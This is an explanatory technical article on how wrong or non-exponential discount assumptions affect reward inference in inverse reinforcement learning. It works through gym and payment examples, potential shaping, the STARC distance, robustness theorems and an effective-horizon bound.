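# Wrong discount factors and time-inconsistent demonstrators in reward learning

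## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and the role of discounting

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person or other agent wants from what they do. It takes a record of choices and returns a reward function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Most choices involve a trade-off between something now and something later, so an IRL method has to assume how the agent weighs the two. Nearly all methods assume that a reward loses the same fraction of its weight with every step of delay. People often don't behave this way. For example, they plan to exercise tomorrow, then stay in when tomorrow comes. The question is how a wrong assumption about delay affects the inferred reward, and how much of the error a better assumption can correct.

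### From rewards to behaviour and back

Reinforcement learning describes a decision problem by its states (the situations that can arise), its actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function R assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example. Someone outside a gym can buy a membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). A member can exercise (−16) or go home (0). After exercising, the member enjoys the benefits (30), and the episode ends.

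The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, each weighted according to how far off it is. In the standard setting, a reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Buying, exercising and enjoying the result therefore has the return −1 − 16γ + 30γ². With the same reward function, the person should join and exercise if γ = 0.9, which gives a return of 8.9, but go home if γ = 0.5, which gives −1.5.

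IRL runs the calculation backwards. The learner sees what the demonstrator does (the demonstrator being whoever makes the observed choices) and looks for a reward function that would produce it. For this it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function turns into a policy. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

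P(a | s) = exp(α Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q\*(s, b))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. The number α, written β in some papers, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best action. For a gym member with γ = 0.9, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 and going home is worth 0. With α = 0.1, the member exercises about three times in four.

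A learner that sees members exercise on three visits out of four, and takes α to be 0.1, concludes that exercising is worth about 11 more than going home. To recover the reward function, it has to separate this 11 into an immediate negative reward for the effort and a discounted benefit one step later. If it already knows that the effort has a reward of −16, the benefit must be 27/γ, which is 30 if γ is 0.9 and 54 if γ is 0.5. Watching the members for longer will not show which is correct, because both give the same odds of exercising. This problem is called partial identifiability, where several reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour and no amount of data can distinguish them.

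Misspecification is a separate problem that arises when the assumed behavioural model differs from the one that produced the data. Skalse and Abate point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) that the standard models all in effect assume the demonstrator is optimal up to some noise, which is usually false for humans. They add that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value was right.

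### Discount functions

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. Four forms matter most.

| Discount function | d(t) | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γ^t | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.349 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t | 1 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.419 |
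| Bounded planning, n = 2 | 1 up to t = n, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These models of discounting differ in the share of the remaining weight that each further step of delay removes. Under exponential discounting this share is constant, here a tenth. Under hyperbolic discounting it shrinks with delay, from half for the first step to a third for the second and only about 9 percent for the tenth. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting replaces this gradual decline with a one-time reduction, multiplying the weight of everything that is not immediate by β, and otherwise discounts exponentially with discount factor δ. A β below 1 represents present bias. The bounded planner gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and no weight to later ones.

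Under exponential discounting, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which summarises how far ahead an agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that the agent can be seen as weighing the future as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and did not care about anything after its death. Its expected lifetime is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The weights fall gradually, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away still has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. When γ is near 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the horizon, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times as long.

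The weights in hyperbolic discounting have no finite sum. With k = 1 they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so an endless stream of rewards can have infinite value. Skalse and Abate deal with this by working mostly with problems that must end after finitely many steps. Lattimore and Hutter raise the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes little else.

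### Preferences that reverse

The standard illustration of hyperbolic discounting uses two pairs of payments. Someone prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30. Each choice is reasonable enough on its own, but if the person's attitude to delay stays the same, in 30 days they will want to reverse the second choice.

No exponential discounter can have both preferences. The first requires 100 > 110γ, so γ must be below 100/110, or about 0.909. The second requires 110γ³¹ > 100γ³⁰, and dividing by γ³⁰ leaves 110γ > 100, so γ must be above 0.909.

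With the weight 1/(1 + kt), t in days, the first preference requires 100 > 110/(1 + k), which holds for every k above 0.1. The second requires 110/(1 + 31k) > 100/(1 + 30k), which simplifies to 10 + 200k > 0 and holds for any positive k. So every k above 0.1 produces the reversal. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use k = 1, which makes the immediate pair worth 100 and 55, and the distant pair worth 3.23 and 3.44. At k = 1 the two payments tie when the earlier one is nine days away, and the person prefers the 100 once it is eight days away. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with the values in the table also reverses, but only on the day the earlier payment becomes immediate, because β cancels out of any comparison between two future payments.

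The gym example works the same way. Skalse and Abate give their agent the discount function 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the agent values joining and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After joining, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. A naive planner does not foresee this reversal, so it pays the fee and then leaves without exercising, whereas a sophisticated planner foresees it and never joins.

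A learner that assumes exponential discounting and optimal choice will infer the wrong rewards from the naive planner, who buys a gym membership and then goes straight home. If the reward for going home is fixed at 0, the only reward functions that fit this behaviour are ones in which paying the fee is no cost and exercise is not worth its effort at the assumed γ. In fact, the fee was a cost, and the person paid it in order to exercise.

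### Only exponential discounting is consistent

An agent is time-inconsistent if it ranks the same future options differently merely because time has passed. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters above are inconsistent in this sense, and no other curve that fits people better than the exponential avoids the problem. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that someone who keeps reconsidering a consumption plan is sure to stick to it only if the discount function d(t) is a constant raised to the power t. In his example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, the decision stands only if the relative importance of the two years is unchanged, which requires the ratio of d(0) to d(1) to equal the ratio of d(1) to d(2).

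Strotz treated smooth consumption paths in continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter prove the result for decision problems in discrete time that may involve chance, and let the agent use a different set of weights at each age. They show that such an agent is consistent in every environment exactly when its weights at any later time are a positive multiple of the weights it gave to the same dates at the start.

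Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so their order stays the same. Conversely, changing the weights of two dates by different factors changes how the agent ranks some pair of rewards. To see this, choose a reward at each date so that the two exactly balance under the old weights. Under the new weights, one is worth less than the other. If that reward is increased slightly, by too little to close the gap, the agent prefers it under the old weights but prefers the other reward under the new ones.

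If the agent applies the same function of delay at every step, consistency implies the exponential form. After one step, the weight on a reward that was t steps away changes from d(t) to d(t − 1). The agent is consistent only if the ratio between these weights is the same for every t ≥ 1, so d(t) = γ d(t − 1). It follows from d(0) = 1 that d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t.

The condition about delay matters because weights attached to calendar dates cause no inconsistency. Strotz distinguishes such weights from discounting by distance in time, using the example of champagne on his birthday: he may care more about 26 September than about other days without caring more and more as it approaches. Similarly, an agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed final date, and nothing after it, is consistent. The bounded planner is inconsistent because its cut-off moves forward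 as time passes. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, such a planner looks only one step ahead and can collect 1/2 at once, or wait and collect 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so it waits for ever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third opportunity and takes 3/4.

A discount function counts as time-inconsistent under the theorem if it leads to a change of plan in at least one environment, but in many others no change may ever show. In IRL, a demonstrator may therefore discount hyperbolically and leave no sign of it in the recorded choices. Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom have serious problems from changing their plans. Small inconsistencies also do little harm, so rounding errors in γ will not produce an agent that waits for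 ever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the value an agent loses by later changing its mind, judged by its initial discount weights, has a bound that shrinks as its successive sets of weights come closer to agreeing.

### Evidence from the laboratory

The most often quoted numbers come from Richard Thaler, who in 1981 asked subjects how much money in one month, one year and ten years would be as good to them as 15 dollars now. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the experimental literature, report median answers of 20, 50 and 100 dollars. These imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent, whereas an exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay. Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, quotes another set of medians from the same study, 30, 60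 and 100 dollars at three months, one year and three years, and the rate again falls as the delay grows.

The simple hyperbola does not fit Thaler's figures either. Solving 15 = A/(1 + kt) for the first three medians, where A is the median and t is the delay in years, gives k values of 4, 2.3 and 0.57 rather than a single value. Frederick and colleagues cite other studies that fitted hyperbolic and exponential curves to such data and found that the hyperbolic ones fit better. These results are good evidence against a constant discount rate, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

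A falling discount rate is also different from a preference reversal, in which preference switches to the earlier reward as both rewards come closer. Frederick and colleagues list four studies that observed reversals in people and two in pigeons. All six found the reversal in one sitting, with subjects holding both preferences at the same time, like the person with the 100 and 110 dollars. Nobody brought them back thirty days later to see whether they would take the 100 dollars. Predicting that they would requires assuming that people will apply the same function of delay next month as they do today. This assumption is plausible but untested by these studies, and it matters for IRL, where the data are usually choices that one person makes over time.

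The falling rates also have a rival explanation. In 2001, Daniel Read measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within them. The rates for the three periods were about equal, so they did not decline with time. But compounding the three rates gave more total discounting than subjects applied to the 24 months as a whole. People seem to discount more in total when someone divides the interval for them, so short delays may show high rates because they are short, not because they are near. Frederick and colleagues reply that this may make little practical difference, since most decisions weigh a later outcome against the present, and a hyperbolic curve would still describe those.

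In their comparison across studies, the estimated discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. But when they leave out studies with horizons of a year or less, the correlation between horizon and discount factor is almost exactly zero. The departure from exponential discounting is therefore mostly at short delays, roughly as the quasi-hyperbolic form assumes.

People do not apply a single discount function to everything. Thaler's subjects were on average indifferent between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, and between 3,000 now and 4,000 in a year. These choices imply a yearly discount rate of 139 percent for the small sum and 29 percent for the large one. The subjects also discounted losses less than gains. An IRL method that assumes one d(t) for all of the demonstrator's rewards is therefore a simplification, even when the curve has the right shape.

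### Three discounts and two uses

Any application of IRL involves three discounts, which are easy to confuse because papers tend to write γ for all of them. The first is the discount the demonstrator actually uses. The second is the discount the learner assumes the demonstrator uses, which is part of the learner's behavioural model. The third is the planning discount, which a system uses when it later optimises the learned reward, and which the system's builder chooses. Even a perfect reward function does not determine what to do until the planning discount is fixed. For example, with the true rewards of the gym, a planner at γ = 0.9 recommends joining and a planner at γ = 0.5 recommends going home.

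How much an error in the assumed discount matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, which aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, from preference elicitation, which aims to find out what the demonstrator wants. For imitation, a false reward function is good enough if it produces the right behaviour. The learner that wrongly assumed γ = 0.5 put the benefit of exercise at 54 instead of 30. If it also plans at 0.5, it values exercising at −16 + 27 = 11 and goes to the gym exactly as often as the people it watched. The two errors cancel only while the planning discount stays at 0.5. At 0.9, the same reward function values exercising at 32.6, about three times the true figure of 11.

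In preference elicitation, errors in the inferred reward function don't cancel out, because the reward function is itself the result. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats the smoking as nearly optimal may predict future smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. This error doesn't matter to a program that only imitates the smoker, but a program designed to help would keep supplying cigarettes if it relied on that model.

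## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong discount factor

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between item A, worth 1 and available immediately, and item B, worth 1.5 and available one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the demonstrator values B at 0.75, which is 0.25 less than A. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with α = 4, it chooses A about 73 percent of the time.

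The learner knows that α is 4 and that A is worth 1. It assumes that all of B's reward comes when B arrives and, wrongly, that the discount factor is 0.9. It correctly infers from the frequency of the two choices that B's present value is 0.75, but then divides by 0.9 instead of 0.5 and concludes that B is worth 0.83 on arrival. As with the gym members, the wrong reward still predicts the observed choices exactly.

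The mistake matters once both items are available immediately. B is then better by 0.5, but the learned reward function ranks A first. Neither item involves a wait, so changing the planning discount would not help.

Let γ_D be the demonstrator's discount factor, γ_L the one the learner assumes, and γ_P the one used for planning. In examples like this one, the learner's estimate of a reward t steps away is the true value times (γ_D/γ_L)^t. The error is modest if γ_D and γ_L are close. With γ_D = 0.95 and γ_L = 0.94, the learner overstates a reward one step away by about 1 percent and a reward ten steps away by about 11 percent.

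A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, although this example suggests that it does. The example is unusually easy because the learner already knows what A is worth and when B's reward comes. A learner that has to infer the whole reward function also faces the problem that rewards can be moved in time without changing behaviour.

### Potential shaping

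Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, changes a reward function without changing any preference between policies. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and let

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Under the new reward function, the agent gains an extra γΦ(s') when it enters state s' and loses Φ(s') when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is also γΦ(s'), and the two cancel. Over a whole course of action, only −Φ(s) for the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the agent does.

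With γ = 0.9 and Φ(s') = 1, the agent gains 0.9 now and loses 1 at the next step. The combined value of these two rewards is zero for an agent that discounts at 0.9, positive for one that discounts at 0.8, and negative for one that discounts at 0.95.

Potential shaping does not change the behaviour predicted by the three standard behavioural models. In the Boltzmann-rational model, it lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This multiplies each action's exponential by exp(−αΦ(s)), which cancels when the exponentials are turned into probabilities. An optimal demonstrator keeps the same best actions. Behaviour is also unchanged in the maximal causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

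This ambiguity is harmless if the learner assumes the right discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that a learner with a correct Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy model will recover the demonstrator's entire ranking of policies. The learner may get the timing of the rewards wrong, but this makes no difference to an agent that discounts at the same rate in the same environment.

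### The same rewards at two discount factors

With any other discount factor, the timing matters. Skalse and Abate show this with an environment of three states, where the agent can go from s0 to s2 either directly or through s1. They take any reward function, add γ₁x to the reward for going from s0 to s1, and subtract x from the reward for going from s1 to s2. This is potential shaping with Φ(s1) = x and Φ = 0 for the other two states.

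At the discount factor γ₁, the value of the detour changes by γ₁x − γ₁x = 0. At another discount factor γ₂, it changes by γ₁x − γ₂x = (γ₁ − γ₂)x. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, an x of the right sign and large enough magnitude reverses the choice at s0.

Here is the example with γ₁ = 0.95, γ₂ = 0.94 and x = 200, starting from a reward function that gives 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour.

| | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
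|---|---|---|
| s0 to s2 directly | 1 | 1 |
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 190 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | −200 |
| Value of the detour at 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the detour at 0.94 | 0 | 2 |
| Better route at 0.95 | direct | direct |
| Better route at 0.94 | direct | detour |

Suppose two demonstrators, one with each reward function, both discount at 0.95. The direct route is better by 1 for both, so with the same α they take it equally often. A learner that assumes 0.94 gets the same data from each and concludes in both cases that the direct route is better by 1. If it also plans at 0.94, that conclusion is correct for the original rewards but wrong for the shaped ones, under which the detour is better by 1 at 0.94.

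### No exact recovery

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first general result of this kind. They asked when a learner with a wrong behavioural model will still infer a reward function with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. If the behavioural model is unaffected by potential shaping at its own discount factor, a learner with any error in that factor is no longer guaranteed to infer such a reward function. This holds in every non-trivial environment, meaning one where the action affects what happens next in at least one state, and for any discount factor used to decide which policies are optimal.

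Skalse and Abate acknowledged that exact agreement is a demanding standard. They thought that if the two discount factors were close, the learned reward function would probably rank policies similarly to the true one. They left this question for later work because answering it requires a measure of how far apart two reward functions are.

### The STARC distance

The ordinary Euclidean distance between reward functions is not a suitable measure. R and 10R can be very far apart even though they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are very close and rank them in opposite orders. For their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate used the STARC distance, which Skalse and five co-authors had introduced separately. To calculate it:

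1. Take all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Choose the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
2. Divide it by its norm, unless the norm is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

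The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If one of them gives every policy the same value and the other does not, the distance is 0.5. The calculation depends on a discount factor, because step 1 involves potential shaping. The natural choice is γ_P, because we care how the learned reward function ranks policies when someone optimises it. In the three-state example, the original and shaped rewards are at distance 0 for γ_P = 0.95 and at distance 1 for γ_P = 0.94.

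The STARC distance is useful because it bounds the worst-case loss in true return from switching to a policy that the learned reward function ranks at least as high as the current one. As a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the distance, and for some switch it is at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

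Two non-trivial reward functions at distance 0.5 are at an angle of 60 degrees, so they still agree to some extent, although the error is large. Skalse and Abate describe this distance as the case where two reward functions are nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated. That is not quite right by their own definition, which puts orthogonal reward functions at a distance of about 0.71 (half of √2, the distance between orthogonal vectors of length 1).

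### ε-robustness and the theorem

Write f for the learner's behavioural model and g for the one that really produces the demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. In other words, when the true reward function is R₂, every reward function that the learner could infer from the behaviour is within ε of it.
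- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. This means that the learner would also be accurate if its model were correct, and it excludes models that succeed only because g happens to avoid their weaknesses.
- Any policy that g can produce, f can produce too, so the learner never observes behaviour that its model cannot explain.
- f and g are different.

Their theorem on discounting applies to behavioural models that are unaffected by potential shaping at their own discount factor, including all three standard ones. In every non-trivial environment and for every γ_P, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if γ_L and γ_D differ at all. A learner that assumes 0.9499 instead of 0.95 therefore has no better guarantee than one that assumes 0.5. By this measure, the expectation in the 2023 paper was wrong.

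Skalse and Abate (2024) restate both the exact result and the distance result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a much longer paper that brings together their earlier work. The theorem is unchanged, but the appendices address the objection that it describes only a worst case.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a reward function, R†, that consists only of potential shaping. In the three-state environment, R† could give γx for going from s0 to s1, −x for going from s1 to s2, and 0 for the direct route. Every policy then has the same value at the discount factor γ. At any other discount factor, the policies differ in value, and −R† ranks them in the opposite order to R†. So R† and −R† lead to the same behaviour at γ, but their STARC distance is 1 at every other discount factor.

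Since γ_L and γ_D differ, γ_P cannot equal both. Suppose first that γ_P differs from γ_L, and construct R† with γ_L. The learner's model then gives the same policy for R† and −R†. A learner that observes this policy could infer either reward, although the two are exact opposites at γ_P. This violates the second condition for every ε below 1.

In this case, a learner that knew γ_D exactly would have the same problem if the resulting system planned at a different discount factor, γ_P, so the wrong assumption about the demonstrator isn't really the cause. The learner would know how the demonstrator ranks policies at γ_D, but this does not determine how policies rank under the same rewards at γ_P.

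If γ_P equals γ_L, it must differ from γ_D, so we construct R† with γ_D instead. A demonstrator whose true reward function is R† then behaves exactly like one whose true reward function is −R†, so the learner may infer the same reward function for both. R† and −R† are at distance 1, so by the triangle inequality no single answer can be less than 0.5 away from both, which gives the 0.5 in the theorem.

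In the three-state example, a demonstrator with reward function R† is indifferent between the two routes and takes each half the time. The learner concludes that the routes are equally good, but one is better at γ_P = γ_L, so the learned reward function is at distance exactly 0.5 from the true one.

### Errors in α are harmless

If the learner gets α wrong, rather than the discount factor, the reward function it infers still ranks every policy correctly. The learner can work out α times the difference in value between two actions from the odds of choosing one over the other. If it assumes α' instead of α, every difference it infers is the true one multiplied by α/α'. The inferred reward function is then the true one multiplied by a positive number, apart from any potential shaping or redistribution between next states, so its STARC distance from the true one is 0 however wrong α' is. Skalse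 and Abate (2023) prove this for the Boltzmann-rational model and for the corresponding weight in the maximal causal entropy model.

The result holds only if the learner can rescale all the rewards. The first example fixed the value of A at 1, so the learner there had to know α. If it had assumed α = 2 instead of 4, it would have estimated the present value of B as 0.5 instead of 0.75.

A Boltzmann-rational learner that only needs the optimal policies can tolerate much more misspecification. According to Skalse and Abate, it will find them whatever the exact form of the noise, as long as the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. The best actions here are the ones that are optimal at the discount factor the learner assumes, so the learner still cannot tolerate errors in γ. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly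 optimal cannot tolerate any misspecification.

### How much the worst case matters

A single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model is not ε-robust. The proof uses a rather special pair, under which the demonstrator is indifferent between its actions, so the theorem may have little bearing on ordinary demonstrators.

The ε-robustness standard is strict. Skalse and Abate show that any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, also fails it when the learner's estimate of the demonstrator's policy is slightly inaccurate. This is because 0.001R and −0.001R both produce nearly random behaviour, so a tiny error can make the learner mistake one for the other. Every learner that estimates a policy from a finite sample will have some error, even if it has the right γ. Failing to be ε-robust therefore does not, on its own, show that a method works badly in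 practice.

In the long paper, Skalse and Abate reply that the result on discounting doesn't depend on a few unusual reward functions, because every reward function R has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour at one discount factor and ranks policies very differently at any other. Adding a large enough multiple of R† to R gives this counterpart. They conclude that assumptions about the true reward function would not change the result.

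However, the multiple may have to be very large. In the three-state example, the shaping changes the value of the detour by (0.95 − 0.94)x, so x must exceed 100 to overturn an advantage of 1 for the direct route. The demonstrator must then have a reward of more than 95 at one step and a penalty of more than 100 at the next, even though the two routes differ in value by only 1. Anyone who knows that all the rewards are moderate can rule this out.

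Longer delays make the reversal easier. If the cost comes 20 steps after the reward instead of one, the change in value is (0.95²⁰ − 0.94²⁰)x, or about 0.068x, so x only has to exceed about 15, with a reward of a little over 5 at the start. Borrowing money is an ordinary example of an early benefit with a larger cost much later.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, it is possible to say exactly what the error is. If the learner knows α and the transition probabilities, and plans at γ_L, its inferred reward function is equivalent to

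R_L(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + (γ_D − γ_L)V(s')

where V(s') is the demonstrator's expected return from acting optimally from s' onwards, discounted at γ_D. To see this, note that the learner values a step at its reward plus γ_L V(s'). With R_L as the reward, this comes to R(s, a, s') + γ_D V(s'), which is the value that the demonstrator puts on the step. The learner therefore predicts the right behaviour. Any other reward function that fits the data ranks policies in the same way at γ_L.

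A learner with the wrong discount factor in effect adds a small share of the next state's value to the reward, or subtracts it. In the first example, choosing B leads to a state worth 1.5, so the learner subtracts 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 from the reward for choosing B. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is equivalent to reducing B's reward on arrival from 1.5 to 0.83.

If all rewards are between −1 and 1 and γ_D = 0.95, V is between −20 and 20. A learner that assumes 0.94 then misjudges the reward at each step by at most 0.2, and the return of any policy by at most 0.2/(1 − 0.94), or about 3.3. Returns at 0.94 can range from about −17 to 17, so an error of 3.3 is noticeable but not overwhelming. If the learner assumes 0.949 instead, the limit falls to about 0.4. So when rewards are bounded and the learner plans at the discount factor it assumes, a small error in γ leads to a small error in the value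 of each policy.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the STARC distance ignores the overall size of the rewards. For example, under R† with x = 1, the demonstrator gets 0.95 on entering s1 and loses 1 on leaving it, which is within the bounds. The learner wrongly concludes that the routes are equally good, and at a discount factor of 0.94 the distance between the learned and true reward functions is 0.5. But choosing the wrong route loses at most 0.01. If other choices in the environment affected the total reward much more and the learner got them right, the STARC distance would be small too.

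### Which assumptions help

Which assumptions help depends on the discount factor used for planning. If the system plans with the demonstrator's discount factor, the main danger is that the learner will choose a needlessly extreme reward function from those that fit the data. A preference for small or simple rewards reduces this risk.

If the system plans at γ_L, the risk is that the demonstrator actually has large rewards and costs that nearly cancel. It doesn't matter which reward function the learner chooses among those that fit its model, because they all rank policies identically at γ_L. But both R and its distant partner could be the true reward function, and knowing something about the demonstrator may rule one of them out. The claim that assumptions about the true reward function make no difference is therefore too strong in this case.

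Skalse and Abate consider restricting the true and learned reward functions to the same limited set, such as the functions that reward only a single transition. No two functions in this set are related by potential shaping, so the proof no longer works. According to the 2023 paper, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal when only one transition is rewarded. This is true if actions have deterministic outcomes, but may be false otherwise. Suppose one action has an even chance of reaching the reward soon, and another is certain to reach it four steps later. The better action depends on whether γ⁴ is greater than 0.5, so waiting is better at γ = 0.9 and gambling is better at γ = 0.5.

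Such a narrow set also has little practical use unless it contains the true reward function, and it may contain no reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour at the wrong γ. A more common restriction, which lets rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state, does not solve the problem, because the learner can still add the expected value of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each action, which has the same effect as ordinary potential shaping.

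The argument also has a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner always chooses from this set if any member fits the data. If the learner's model is ε-robust within the set, the learned reward function will be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. Skalse and Abate suggest that the set could be reward functions of low complexity. For the guarantee to be useful, someone would still have to show that the set is likely to contain the demonstrator's reward function and that it does not contain pairs of reward functions that shaping makes indistinguishable.

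All these results on γ assume the learner has enough data to know the demonstrator's policy exactly. When data are scarce, there is a separate trade-off, and assuming a shorter horizon than the true one can sometimes help.

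## When a shorter assumed horizon gives better results

With few demonstrations, a learner may imitate the demonstrator better if it assumes a discount factor below the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this in simulations. They argue that a shorter horizon leaves the learner fewer policies to choose from, so it is less likely to overfit, that is, to match the few choices it has seen but get the others wrong.

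This finding is compatible with the theorem that any error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward function badly wrong, because a learner can imitate the demonstrator well even with a false reward function.

### Fewer policies to choose from

Suppose a demonstrator faces ten separate choices between a reward of 1 now and another reward one step later. The learner knows only that each later reward lies between 0 and 2. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.4, waiting is worth at most 0.8, so the only policy it can infer is never to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth up to 1.8, and the learner can infer any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

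After seeing three of the ten choices, the learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 still has 2⁷ = 128 policies that fit. If it guesses the other seven choices at random, it gets 3.5 wrong on average. The learner that assumes 0.4 is wrong only where the demonstrator waits. If the demonstrator waits only once, the shorter horizon gives better results, even if the demonstrator discounts at 0.9. If the demonstrator waits eight times, this learner makes eight mistakes, and more data will not correct them.

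Xu and colleagues study this trade-off for a demonstrator that always acts optimally at γ_D. The learner sees N state-action pairs from the demonstrator. It uses γ_L both to infer a reward function and to plan, so γ_P = γ_L. They judge the resulting policy by its return under the demonstrator's true rewards and discount factor.

### The bound

Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

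loss ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ_L)²] × √( ln(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ_D − γ_L) / ((1 − γ_D)(1 − γ_L))

- The loss is the difference in return between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, in the starting state where this difference is largest.
- R_max is the largest possible reward, and all rewards lie between 0 and R_max.
- |S| is the number of states, and N is the number of demonstrated pairs.
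- |Π| is the number of different policies that can be optimal at γ_L under the reward functions the learner considers.
- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

The term after the plus sign is the horizon error, an upper bound on the return a planner can miss by using γ_L. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1 − γ_D) and 1/(1 − γ_L), and shrinks to zero as γ_L approaches γ_D.

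The part before the plus sign is the estimation error, which comes from inferring the wrong rewards. If the inferred reward is wrong by up to e at each step, a policy's return at γ_L is wrong by up to e/(1 − γ_L), and the difference between two policies' returns is wrong by up to twice that. Xu and colleagues take e to be R_max/(1 − γ_L) times the square root in the formula. The estimation error therefore grows with γ_L and falls as N increases.

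Together, the two errors can make the bound smallest at a γ_L below γ_D. As N increases, this best value moves up towards γ_D.

The bound is too loose for choosing γ_L in practice. With 100 states, 100 demonstrated pairs, γ_D = 0.99, R_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ_L = 0.9, the horizon error is 90, and the estimation error is 37 even if |Π| is only 1. The bound is then 127, although no policy can lose more than 100.

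### Gaps in the proof

The explanation requires |Π| to grow with the horizon. Xu and colleagues prove that |Π| never falls as γ_L rises. They count one policy at γ_L = 0 and, in an environment they construct, at least |S|(|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) policies as γ_L approaches 1, where |A| is the number of actions. The count of one is correct only if the learner already knows which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state.

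Even then, |Π| does not grow once γ_L is above zero. Suppose a policy is optimal for R at γ, with optimal values V(s). At any other positive discount factor γ', the same policy is optimal for

R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ/γ' − 1)V(s)

The added amount depends only on the state, so it shifts the value of every action in that state equally and leaves the immediately best action unchanged. Any policy that is possible with a discount factor of 0.99 is therefore also possible with 0.01. A shorter horizon restricts the learner only if something, such as the cap of 2 in the example with ten choices, also limits how large later rewards can be relative to immediate ones.

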